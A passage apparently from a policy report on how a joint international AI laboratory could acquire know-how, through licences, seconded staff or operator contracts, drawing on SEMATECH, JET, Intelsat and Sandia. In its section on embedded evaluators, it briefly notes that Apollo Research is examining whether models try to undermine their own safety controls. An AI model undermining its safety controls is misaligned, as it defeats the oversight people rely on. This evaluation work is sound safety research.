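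Licensees could not necessarily run a German process at once, despite the 20% rise in patents. The hardest to copy was probably the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure, using a catalyst (a substance that speeds up a reaction). The United States could turn ammonia into nitrates for explosives instead of importing nitrates from Chile. The German company BASF had put the process into production in 1913, and the historian Anthony Travis calls the United States "a late starter". BASF's patents gave the temperatures and pressures in detail but were vague about the catalysts and how to prepare them.

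President Wilson chose Sheffield, Alabama, for a nitrate plant on 28 September 1917. According to *Nitrate Plant* in ROAR, a University of North Alabama archive, construction of two plants began late that year, and both were nearly complete within a year. Plant No. 1 used an American version of the Haber process that nobody had run on that scale, and it never reached regular production. Plant No. 2 used the older cyanamide process, which its builder, American Cyanamid, had been running at Niagara Falls for years. Plant No. 2 worked in trials around the end of the war, too late to help the war effort.

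Both plants had wartime money, the same climate and much the same deadline, but only one worked, and its staff had done the work before. American firms did get Haber-type ammonia plants working in the 1920s, so the knowledge could be recovered, but the war had ended by then.

### Copying German documents after 1945

After the Second World War the Allies tried something similar with German industry. Teams from Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States went into factories and research institutes, copied patent applications, production data and scientific journals, and looked for the people who could explain them. Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* quotes the historian Douglas O'Reagan calling it "the largest-scale technology transfer program in history".

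In *Taking Nazi technology*, O'Reagan (2019) titles his chapter on the American effort "High Hopes, Narrow Gains, and Long-Term Lessons". The Lawyers, Guns & Money review of the book (2019) describes the actual haul as fairly limited but the influence on intellectual property law as deep. No estimate like Moser and Voena's exists for this case, so the size of the gains is harder to judge. German industry may have had less to teach American firms than wartime rumour suggested, in which case better documents would not have helped much.

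Still, O'Reagan recounts that after the investigators had the drawings, they went on to question, hire and sometimes kidnap hundreds of scientists and engineers, which suggests that they did not think the drawings were enough. The engineers taken abroad are a separate and better-known case than the documents.

### A vaccine made without its maker

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions that make the body's cells build a harmless piece of a virus. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna to share the know-how behind their COVID-19 vaccines, and all three declined. The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine* reported in 2022 that the WHO had instead picked a consortium including Afrigen, a biotechnology company in Cape Town, to develop its own process. Afrigen would then teach it to 15 partners in poorer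 countries. The programme began on 21 June 2021 with a €39 million grant to fund it until 2026, according to the Medicines Patent Pool (2022), a UN-backed body that negotiates licences for medicines.

Afrigen needed only two months to develop a vaccine, largely from a Moderna recipe that was available online, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO's mRNA Vaccine Hub Faces Uncertainty and Shortfalls*. Patents did not stop Afrigen at this stage because Moderna had promised in 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic.

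Everything after the laboratory batch took much longer. Health Policy Watch's *Has South Africa Made Moderna's Vaccine?* reported that Afrigen still needed help with, among other things, some standard operating procedures and the ratios of the fats that enclose the mRNA. Afrigen's chief executive, Petro Terblanche, hoped that an experienced company would help with larger-scale production, but none did. American government scientists partly made up for this by offering starting material, technology transfer and training, according to Devex's *US forges partnership with South Africa's mRNA tech transfer hub*.

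Sources disagree about when Afrigen's facility received the certificate of good manufacturing practice it needs to make doses for trials in people. Health Policy Watch's *Failure Was Never an Option* puts the award almost four years after the hub's selection, or about spring 2025. The Medicines Patent Pool gives May 2026. It also reports that Afrigen's technology consists of a process and 14 analytical methods, tested before clinical trials, and that Biovac, the hub's manufacturing partner, was still working on scale-up in October 2026. According to Devex's *South Africa's mRNA hub confronts old problems and new directions*, Terblanche had expected the first scale-up package in 12 months and a commercial one six months later.

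Missing know-how doesn't explain all of this. Afrigen was also building a factory to pharmaceutical standards, and demand for COVID-19 vaccines collapsed in the meantime. The fairest comparison is with Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer that Moderna hired in May 2020 and helped directly. Lonza was making the vaccine's active ingredient for public supply within about a year, probably in part because it started with far more manufacturing experience than Afrigen.

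Terblanche doesn't think compulsory licensing would have been better. She says in Devex's *Moderna's patents stand in way of mRNA vaccine hub's grand vision* that poorer countries have seen few successful compulsory licences, and calls voluntary licensing "a much more constructive process". Her hub had the legal freedom to copy and a published recipe, but no company was willing to help it.

### Synthetic rubber

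Unlike Afrigen and the Sheffield plant, the American synthetic rubber programme began with a licence. In 1930 Standard Oil and the German chemical company IG Farben set up a joint company for their shared patents. The firm that originated a technology took five-eighths of the new patent and the other took three-eighths, according to PSLC, a polymer-teaching centre. A joint laboratory could use a similar split for improvements it makes to a company's recipe. In 1939 the two firms agreed that Standard would hold the rights in the United States, Britain and France, including those to Buna, a synthetic rubber. IG Farben handed over the patents, but after war broke out it declined to send the technical information on making Buna.

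American firms had to work out the rest, and were well placed to do so. Several already had small synthetic rubber operations, and chemists had known how to make the material for over two decades, according to Technical Reports and Standards' *The Synthetic Rubber Project*, a Library of Congress history. In December 1941 Japan's entry into the war threatened about nine-tenths of the US supply of natural rubber. Standard Oil, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber agreed to share patents and trade secrets through a government corporation. Eleven university research groups joined them in early 1942, according to PSLC.

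By March 1942 the firms had settled on a single "mutual recipe" of about three parts butadiene to one part styrene, both petroleum-based chemicals. Firestone made the first bale in April. In September the *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) advised President Roosevelt on what the country should do about rubber. Output rose from almost nothing in 1941 to more than 700,000 tons in 1945. The government paid for the plants, and each firm used its own staff to run the ones assigned to it.

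Since every plant used the same recipe, a fix found in one could help the others. The firms and universities produced 8,000 technical reports on meetings, processes and tyre tests. Their readers already made the same product, so an engineer at Goodyear could read a Firestone report and know what it left out. Information also passed in every direction, whereas under most licences it passes from the supplier to the recipient.

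The programme was less good at finding something new. Morris (2017), a history of the government research effort from 1942 to 1956, concludes that it ultimately failed at this and that competition is the better way to stimulate innovation. Morris accepts that government programmes are far better at improving existing products than at creating new ones. A joint laboratory that pools several companies' recipes may therefore catch up quickly and then struggle to get ahead.

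### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

The closest test in AI itself started on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek published a paper on the method and released the weights on terms that let anyone train other models on R1's answers. It did not release the training data or the settings for the main stages (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, their survey of attempts to reproduce the model, found that these had produced many datasets and models within a little over three months.

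DeepSeek had also made smaller models by training existing open ones on 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated by R1. Other teams quickly matched their performance. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6%. Light-R1 reached 73.0% at the same size with roughly a tenth as many examples, and AM reached 72.7% with nearly twice as many. LIMO reached 57.1% with only 817 carefully chosen problems.

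*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that the model OpenThinker-32B beat R1 on the mathematics test MATH500 with 14% of the training data. But Zhang and colleagues note that MATH500 questions had leaked into several of the open datasets, including OpenThoughts, the collection from which OpenThinker takes its name. In their comparison, only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports mention proper checks for such leaks, so Light-R1's result is more trustworthy than OpenThinker's.

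The teams had to rediscover a lot. Hugging Face collected solutions to 220,000 mathematics problems and found that training on a subset of 94,000 produced a better model than training on the full set, perhaps because the other problems were too easy. Another company, Bespoke Labs, kept only 25% of its examples when it checked answers with fixed rules, but 73% when it used a language model as the judge. DeepSeek's engineers presumably knew things of this kind already and could have explained them quickly.

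None of these results reproduces R1, which has 671 billion parameters and started from a large model that DeepSeek had already trained. Hugging Face's plan had three stages: copy the small models, repeat DeepSeek's trial-and-error training, and run the whole sequence. The fast successes belong mainly to the first stage. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the model reasons, also acknowledges that the causes of some behaviour are hard to identify because DeepSeek has not disclosed its data.

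Besides using the paper, the teams gave R1 hundreds of thousands of problems and trained on its answers. This amounts to questioning the supplier at great length without taking up its employees' time. A licence that includes a company's best model, with permission to train on its answers, would give a joint laboratory the same help. Access to the company's agents and their logs could also help with the training process.

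### When a licence is enough

Comparing the cases suggests that a licence works when the technique is mature, the recipient is skilled and someone is available to answer the recipient's questions. Mature here means that several separate teams have made the technique work, so its common failures are familiar.

| Case | Mature? | Skilled recipient? | Who answered questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
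| German chemical patents | Mostly, in Germany | Became so | Nobody | 20% more US invention, mostly years later |
| Sheffield Plant No. 1 | Only in Germany | No | Nobody | Never in regular production |
| German documents after 1945 | Mostly | Yes | Captured or hired Germans | Fairly limited gains |
| Afrigen | No | Partly | US government scientists | Laboratory vaccine in two months, certified factory in four to five years |
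| Synthetic rubber | Mostly | Yes | Rival firms and universities | Mass production within about two years |
| DeepSeek-R1's small models | Partly | Yes | R1 itself | Matched in about three months |

The six cases are too few and too uneven to show which condition matters most. Money doesn't explain the pattern, since wartime governments paid for both the Sheffield plant and the rubber programme. The recipients' skill probably matters more than the technology's maturity. Many of the R1 teams were already good at training models, and they coped with a method only a few weeks old. The Sheffield engineers couldn't run a process that had worked for four years in Germany. This is a problem for the blueprints that would set up a joint laboratory first and license technology into it afterwards, because a licence is of little use until the laboratory has hired people who have trained large models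 themselves.

A licence is probably enough for such a team to reproduce an existing model of moderate size, or to adopt methods that several companies already use, but it is unlikely to be enough for the largest new training runs. Few companies have done those, and if jhallard is right that their own staff sometimes can't explain why a run succeeded, they don't always have a complete recipe to license.

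A joint laboratory could start by licensing a model one generation old, paying for a fixed number of hours from the company's engineers, and counting how many it uses. If its staff need only a few calls a week, the licence is working, but if they need the same three engineers every day, it would be simpler to ask the company to lend those engineers.

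## Borrowing staff from private laboratories

A lent engineer brings know-how that no licence covers, and she probably returns to her company having learned something. But the company decides whom to lend, and it has good reason not to send its best people.

The secondment agreement has to settle who pays the engineer, who directs her work, how long she stays and whether she can return to her old job. It also has to settle what she may tell the joint laboratory about her employer's methods, what she may take back to her employer, and whether the joint laboratory may offer her a permanent post. SEMATECH, an American chip consortium, handled most of this well, but the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion laboratory, got pay badly wrong.

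### SEMATECH

In 1987 and 1988, fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and AT&T, set up SEMATECH to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The Defense Department paid about half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, gives the fullest account of how SEMATECH borrowed staff.

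By September 1989, SEMATECH's member companies had 197 employees on loan to it. Of these, 181 were engineers or managers in the operating divisions, where they filled 51% of the posts. They usually came for two years. Permanent employees normally worked in areas such as finance, law and human resources, which involved little technology that anyone could take away with them. Companies that paid in more could generally send more people, and each sent between 3 and 27. The companies kept paying their salaries, and SEMATECH reimbursed them.

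SEMATECH asked for people with five to ten years of directly relevant experience who were among the top 10–15% in their field. One senior manager on loan told GAO that his company screened seven applicants for each one it sent for interview. He also wanted people who had been at the company for about five years, because by then they knew many colleagues there. An AI engineer on loan with similar contacts could phone a colleague who remembers an old fault.

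Most of the screening happened before SEMATECH met any candidates, and SEMATECH itself turned down only a handful. GAO checked the files of 20 randomly chosen people on loan. Ten had at least one "outstanding" rating from an interviewer, six had nothing better than "acceptable", and four files had no rating form. Five of the six people rated no better than "acceptable" had arrived in late 1988 or January 1989, when SEMATECH was growing fastest. A new AI laboratory would face the same risk of accepting weaker staff in its first year, when it has the most posts to fill and is least sure what it needs.

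SEMATECH also promised not to hire anyone on loan from a member company unless that company agreed. Without that promise, members would probably have held back their good people and learned less from SEMATECH's work.

By the end of June 1989, 41 people on loan had left.

| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Finished the assignment and went back to their company | 12 |
| Belonged to the start-up team in California and did not want to move to Texas | 9 |
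| Had come only on a temporary assignment | 8 |
| Retired or resigned from their company | 8 |
| Went back because they did not fit in | 3 |
| Left early for a job that their company offered | 1 |

Without the start-up team and temporary staff, 24 people remain. Half of them finished their loans, and a third left their company, so neither SEMATECH nor the company kept them. These figures make the scheme look worse than it probably was, because SEMATECH was less than two years old and few people could have completed a two-year loan.

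Later evidence is more favourable. By 1992 about 60% of SEMATECH's technical staff were on loan, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). The auditors interviewed 19 of the 79 people who had returned to their companies over about a year, and almost all said they would do it again. Thirteen thought the loan had helped their careers there. Members' executives rated the quality of the people on loan as high or very high, but they were judging staff their own companies had chosen.

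How a company treats its first returners affects who volunteers next. SEMATECH's chief administrative officer expected good people to keep coming only while they saw the posting as a step up. The senior manager whose company screened applicants heavily wanted strong people from the beginning because they would attract others.

### Lending engineers without the right to use what they know

SEMATECH had too little time to develop its own starting technology, so it borrowed from two members. IBM provided the process for a 4-megabit memory chip and brought in engineers from its Vermont plant to help install it. AT&T provided the process for a 64-kilobit memory chip of another type. It also lent staff from two plants and sent partly finished wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips.

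AT&T considered its process proprietary, so SEMATECH could not give the step-by-step production data to the other members. AT&T's engineers did their job and SEMATECH made the chip, but the other companies couldn't use the result. SEMATECH's chief operating officer then said that the members would gain nothing from raising the yield, the share of chips that work.

For the next generation, SEMATECH paid Hewlett-Packard to design the test devices and planned to give every member the production data. A joint AI laboratory could face a restriction like AT&T's if a company lent engineers to reproduce its training recipe but barred the other companies' staff from seeing the settings. Those staff would then be unable to work on the laboratory's own model.

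Some of this secrecy was unnecessary. GAO reports that members often found they were protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. Brundage, by contrast, expects that each AI company knows things the others do not. Both could be true of different parts of the work, and a company can't tell which of its secrets the others already know until somebody compares them.

### What the borrowed staff achieved

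In 1992 GAO thought SEMATECH was on schedule to show that companies could make advanced chips using only American equipment. That would bring American equipment level with Japan's, but Japanese manufacturers would still have better yields. SEMATECH had promised to regain world leadership in the same period, but GAO said this was more than SEMATECH could reasonably accomplish.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH members with other chip firms and estimated that the consortium led its members to spend about $300 million a year less on research. They took this as a sign that members had stopped duplicating one another's research. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, object that the effect was small and only marginally significant, and that a fall in spending cannot show why firms joined. They add that members increased their funding of the consortium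 after government money ended in 1996.

Neither study separates the effect of the loaned staff from that of everything else SEMATECH did. The best evidence on their effect is what member companies' executives told government auditors, cited by Irwin and Klenow. Several said that SEMATECH's technology spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction" and that sending staff to Texas had been useful.

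Lending staff was harder for small firms. Executives at several of them, including Cypress Semiconductor, said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. This would matter to smaller AI companies too, especially if only a few of their employees know how to run a large training job.

Three member companies had left SEMATECH by early 1993, complaining that it had drifted from developing manufacturing processes towards funding equipment makers. Companies that lend people evidently want a say in what those people work on. SEMATECH required members to give two years' notice before leaving, which gave it time to replace their staff.

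A joint AI laboratory would ask more of the companies lending it staff than SEMATECH did. SEMATECH did not design chips, and its rules barred it from selling them. Its members shared what they called "precompetitive" information about manufacturing and kept competing on chips. A joint laboratory would build advanced models, which are what the lending companies sell, so those companies would have a stronger motive to send people they could spare.

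Japan's VLSI project, which partly inspired SEMATECH according to Flamm and Wang, similarly separated joint research from the companies' own work. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, the packing of huge numbers of transistors onto one chip. Between 1976 and 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba lent researchers to a joint laboratory of about 100 people. Its director, Yasuo Tarui, came from a government laboratory rather than from one of the five rivals. The joint laboratory concentrated on tools they all needed, such as machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons. Most of the money went to work in the companies' own laboratories.

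AI also has shared tools of this kind, including training software, safety tests and methods for keeping large clusters running. Companies would probably lend good people for that work. Neither chip project is evidence that they would lend such people to train a rival to their own best model.

### Unequal pay at the Joint European Torus

JET, at Culham in Oxfordshire, was an experiment in nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. Its members were Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, and the fusion research organisations of the participating countries. One of these, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), hosted the project. It began in 1978 with a planned life of 12 years, but governments extended it three times, to the end of 1999.

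The Court of First Instance's *Eagle and Others v Commission* (2004) sets out the staff rules in Article 8 of JET's statutes. Everyone on the project team worked under one director, and JET bore all staff costs. Each person's employer depended on where they came from.

- Under Article 8.4, people from the UKAEA stayed on their UKAEA contracts. This was a secondment in the usual sense.
- Under Article 8.5, the European Commission normally hired people from the other members into temporary posts of its own. These paid more.
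- Under Article 8.8, those other members promised to re-employ their own people when their work at JET ended. JET called this promise a "return ticket".

At JET, two physicists could win their posts in the same competition, report to the same director and earn different salaries for the same work. British staff asked to become Commission employees, and sued when the Commission refused. In 1987 the European Court of Justice ruled against them in *Ainsworth v Commission and Council*. The court agreed that the rules deliberately treated them differently, but accepted the difference because JET was a research project with a limited life and because the UKAEA, as host, had responsibilities that no other member had.

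Both reasons became weaker as JET went on. In 1990, 206 people signed a petition to the European Parliament, and in 1991 the Parliament said it was concerned that the pay gap would cause tension. In 1996 the Court of First Instance, a lower court, looked at the rules again. By then JET's life had been extended considerably, the UKAEA had a smaller role in running it, and a labour dispute had disrupted the work. The court ruled the unequal treatment unlawful, but it refused the UKAEA staff damages because it did not think the breach was serious enough.

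On the same day, the court ruled on the case of a British manager who had tried to get round the problem. According to the Court of First Instance's *Peter Esmond Stott v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), Stott had run one of JET's experimental divisions since 1981. He obtained a return ticket from a Swedish institute so that Sweden, rather than Britain, could lend him to JET. JET's director said he couldn't proceed, citing the budget and the project's expected end in 1996. The court held that staff from the host must be as free as other staff to change their lending organisation.

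In October 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers tried to fix the rules by having every member lend staff to JET in the same way. Staff would stay employed by their home organisation, on its terms, and receive an allowance while at JET. This ended the division between British and Commission contracts for newcomers, but pay could still differ, because a German and a British engineer would each earn whatever their own employer paid. Existing staff needed separate transitional arrangements. The Council later told the court that JET recruited nobody after the change, so the new rules were never really tested.

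The pay dispute nearly stopped the work. *Dispute threatens JET extension* (Physics World, May 1999) reported that JET would close at the end of the year unless all 16 participating countries signed a new agreement, and that some might refuse while the pay case was unresolved. Under the new arrangement, the UKAEA would run the machine and scientists from other countries would make short visits, on their own countries' pay. Derek Stork, who headed one of JET's heating systems, admitted that the research could become less coherent without a dedicated project team. JET ran until 2023, but it dealt with the pay problem partly by giving up its permanent international team.

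The largest bill came from workers who had not been seconded. According to the Commission, JET's statutes did not let it recruit its own staff, so it filled gaps with people employed by outside companies on one-year contracts. Thirteen of them, including draughtsmen, engineers and physicists, brought the 2004 case. Eight had been at JET for ten years or more. The Commission admitted in court that their qualifications and experience were similar to those of the official team. Some contract workers led groups.

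*£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007), by the claimants' barristers at Monckton Chambers, reports that the court found "serious misconduct" and "long-term discrimination". In July 2007 it ordered the Commission to pay almost £30 million to more than 100 people, an average of somewhat under £300,000 each. Another 110 people later lost because they had claimed too late (*Allen and Others v Commission (Appeal)*).

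A joint AI laboratory would probably have a wider pay gap than JET, because frontier companies pay engineers far more than most public employers do, partly in shares. The gap is easier to defend if the loan is short and the engineer has a real job to return to. JET's lawyers could make that argument in 1987, but it was harder to make by 1996, when the temporary arrangement had lasted 18 years.

### Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI

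Since October 2026, staff have also moved in the other direction, with two AI companies letting outside evaluators work on their premises to check their models and safety practices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this access. They used to test a finished model shortly before release, but serious problems can arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally. Problems can also come from weak monitoring, which testing the model won't reveal.

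Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to reduce the gap between what the company understands about its systems and what an outsider can. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require them to remove some sensitive findings from their reports.

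The first big test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

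OpenAI followed on 16 November with a more limited programme, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls.
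- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's tests of how its models behave (in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

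The most useful rules for a joint laboratory are those about conversations with employees, where unwritten know-how would come out. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which it cannot publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI thus has tighter control over the publication of what employees tell visitors than of what visitors find in files.

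Depending on the agreement, visitors on these terms can examine source code, training data and checkpoints, and question the engineers about past work. They can also see whether the company notices its own mistakes. A government considering buying a company's know-how could learn from such a team whether the company keeps good records and how many people the work depends on.

They would learn much less about how to train a frontier model. Ai2 needed more than six weeks to train its largest model, so a visitor staying six weeks might not see even one such run from start to finish. Evaluators also watch and test but don't help train the model. And Anthropic removed information from METR's report because competitors could use it, and a joint laboratory would want that information most.

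A joint laboratory could still copy the practical arrangements. It could send six of its own engineers to a company for a full training run, with desks, accounts and the right to ask questions, but under a contract that let them use what they learned after they returned. The company would presumably charge a lot, but it might still prefer this to lending its own staff, because its engineers would stay at the company.

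### Terms to agree before anyone moves

- Pay. The home employer goes on paying salary and any shares, and the joint laboratory refunds an agreed part. The same rule applies to every country and company. Anyone who does the same work through an outside contractor for more than a year or so gets equivalent terms.
- Direction. The joint laboratory's director decides what people work on. The home company can't recall them early except for reasons listed in the contract, and it gives long notice if it wants to stop lending.
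- Length. Two years is a reasonable default, since it covers several training runs. With 200 people on two-year loans, about two would leave every week, so each should overlap with a successor for a month or more. There should also be a maximum stay, perhaps four years, so that a temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent as JET's did.
- Return. The company promises in writing a job at least as good as the old one, with the pay rises that colleagues received in the meantime. People may also change their lending organisation without losing their place.
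- Knowledge. An annex lists the code, settings and logs that each person may use, and whether staff from other companies may see them. Another lists what they may take home. The loan should include the company's AI agents, because an engineer who is used to directing them may get far less done without them. For American engineers, the annex also has to fit the export rules on talking to foreign colleagues, and some posts will require a security clearance.
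- Hiring. The joint laboratory makes no job offer without the home company's consent. The company could agree in advance that a few people a year may stay, since a laboratory whose every expert goes home would have trouble building up skills of its own.

A company can meet all these terms and still send its second-best people. Several signs would suggest that it is doing so.

- It offers one candidate for each post and no choice.
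- It can release someone next week, with no handover.
- The people it offers don't appear among those who launched, watched or repaired its recent training runs, and the rebuild test never pointed to them as the ones with the answers.
- They joined the company recently and don't know whom to phone there.
- Most of them come from a project that the company has just cancelled.
- Earlier returners got worse jobs than they left, or resigned.

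Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation. A new recruit may be brilliant, and a cancelled project may have had an excellent team. A company that complains about the timing and wants its engineers back before its next big training run is annoying to deal with, but is probably lending people it values.

The joint laboratory can also test the company's willingness to lend staff by asking for engineers by name. If the company refuses every time, or the engineers won't leave their colleagues, the laboratory may do better to pay the company to run the programme with its teams where they are.

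## Hiring a private laboratory to run the joint programme

Under an operator contract, the states pay an existing company to run their programme, and nobody has to change employer. The engineers keep their colleagues, their codebase and their AI agents, so the programme can start much sooner than a new laboratory could. The states would own the resulting model, but they might still need the company to make the next one.

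### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan of this kind is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). The nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to the supply of chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later.

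The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. MacAskill would reserve 10% for all countries that agree not to train frontier models on their own, and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise carry out, and own the resulting models. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 arithmetic operations, and allows exceptions if the project approves the run and can check that the new model won't be able to automate much AI research. MacAskill supports the ban mainly because it would give one project enough of a lead to slow down, or stop for a few months, when the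 technology becomes dangerous. The ban would also give companies a strong reason to bid, since the losers would have to give up their largest training runs.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including which company to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty leaves out the condition about founders, perhaps by accident, and the eight smaller founders would be much weaker without it. The United States could block any choice of company by itself, but if no later member voted with the founders, it would need nearly all of the other eight to approve one, because the nine together hold 67% of the votes.

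MacAskill calls the details almost certainly "off-base", and says he published them to give people something concrete to criticise. In a footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe.

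He took the model from Intelsat, the satellite organisation. Rose Hadshar and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that Intelsat benefited both the United States and its allies more than an American system would have. The allies were much less happy with it at the time.

### How Comsat ran the satellite system

Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962 as a private, profit-making company to represent the United States in a global satellite system. In 1964, 19 countries set up Intelsat and made Comsat its manager. Comsat recommended which satellites to buy, placed the contracts and ran the network from day to day. *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT* (Shifflet, 1985) reports that Comsat also cast the American votes, which started at about 60% and under the rules could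 never fall below 50.5%. The committee supervising Comsat therefore rarely overruled it.

The network itself was a success. Intelsat had 82 members by 1971, and its newest satellites carried 4,000 circuits, compared with 240 on the first.

European members had also hoped to learn how to make satellites, but they were disappointed. Foreign firms received 2.3% of the contract work on the second generation of satellites and 4.6% on the third. Their share rose to 36% for the first four satellites of the next generation, then fell below 10% after complaints, mostly from Comsat, about delays and technical problems. The US State Department stopped some technical information from leaving the country because satellites and ballistic missiles use similar technology. Several members thought this was an excuse to protect an American monopoly. Members found it hard to question Comsat's recommendations,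 since managing the system had given it technical and financial expertise that they lacked.

The Europeans had insisted in 1964 that the first agreement be temporary, and this was their best protection. When talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, France and Germany were planning their own regional satellite system, which made their threat to leave believable. Comsat wanted to stay on as manager, but the State Department was more willing to concede. In 1970 Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, which both sides accepted. No country would have more than 40% of the votes on the new board, and Comsat would stay under contract for six more years before an international staff took over.

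The new treaty took effect in February 1973. According to JAXA's *Article XII*, the Japanese space agency's copy of the management terms, Intelsat was to begin with a Secretary General who could not supervise Comsat. The Secretary General could observe Comsat's negotiations for major contracts but couldn't take part. Only the Director General, due to take office by the end of 1976, would have authority over the company. Comsat (1974) announced that Intelsat would reimburse all its costs and pay it an annual fee.

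Comsat's magazine, *Satellite Pathways* (1977), reported that Intelsat's board decided in June 1977 that there was "only one source of supply", Comsat, for the technical services it would need after Comsat's management contract ended. The contract ended on 31 December 1978. Intelsat's own staff took over operations, and Intelsat now owned the operations centre and the spacecraft control centre, which Comsat had provided. But Intelsat still bought specialised technical work under two contracts, three years of laboratory services, and system planning and maintenance, for which it sought no other bids, from Comsat (*Satellite Pathways*, 1979). Comsat kept the research laboratory it had set up in 1967 to support its work as manager, and the laboratory was still working for Intelsat in the 1990s.

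Intelsat had a fixed deadline and several years to hire people to take over running its satellite system from Comsat. It learned to run the system but did not acquire Comsat's research capability. It also didn't need to know how to build satellites, because it bought them from manufacturers such as Hughes and Ford Aerospace. A company running a joint AI programme would both manage the programme and build the AI systems, so it would be considerably harder to replace than Comsat was.

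### Changing the contractor at Sandia

The US Department of Energy owns a network of national laboratories and hires contractors to run almost all of them. The government keeps the site and the equipment, and the contractor manages the laboratory and employs the staff. Sandia, in New Mexico, does engineering for American nuclear weapons and has changed contractors several times.

The University of California first ran Sandia as part of Los Alamos, but wanted to give it up because its governing board thought a university should not work on weapons in peacetime. In 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take over. According to Furman (1988), *Contracting in the National Interest*, AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, insisted on no profit and no fee, since a company that made money from bombs could expect bad publicity. He also wanted an assurance that the contract would not count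 against AT&T in an antitrust case, in which the Justice Department was trying to break up the combination of research and manufacturing that made the company suitable for the job. He received a friendly response, but the case went ahead. An AI company is unlikely to work for nothing, but it would probably ask for a similar assurance if the programme involved cooperating with its rivals.

The government relied on AT&T's judgement before it hired the company. Mervin Kelly, whose study supported the case for an industrial operator, was executive vice-president of AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories. Bell's president sat on an advisory committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, which was choosing the operator. AT&T doesn't appear to have schemed to get the work, and already had more defence contracts than it wanted. But the people best able to advise the government worked for the companies it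 might hire, and the same would be true of AI.

In November 1949 about 1,700 university employees moved to the payroll of Sandia Corporation, a subsidiary that AT&T's manufacturing arm had set up only to run the laboratory. They carried on with the same work. In 1993 the Department of Energy held a competition and chose Martin Marietta, a defence company, for a five-year contract. It announced the result on 26 July, and Martin Marietta took over on 1 October. Sandia Lab News' *DOE Picks Martin Marietta to Manage Sandia* (1993) reported that employees were asking about job cuts, union contracts and early retirement, and that the two sides were still negotiating some details of benefits.

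The handover could happen this quickly because Martin Marietta took over Sandia Corporation itself, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Staff therefore had the same employer in October as in September. A Honeywell subsidiary began running the laboratories in 2017. Los Alamos also changed operators, in 2006 and 2018.

AT&T could have taken little away from Sandia, because the government owned the buildings and equipment and the staff worked for a subsidiary with only one customer. Under MacAskill's contract, by contrast, engineers from OpenAI or Anthropic would presumably keep their shares in the company, use its codebase, and perhaps work on both the joint programme and the company's commercial products in the same week.

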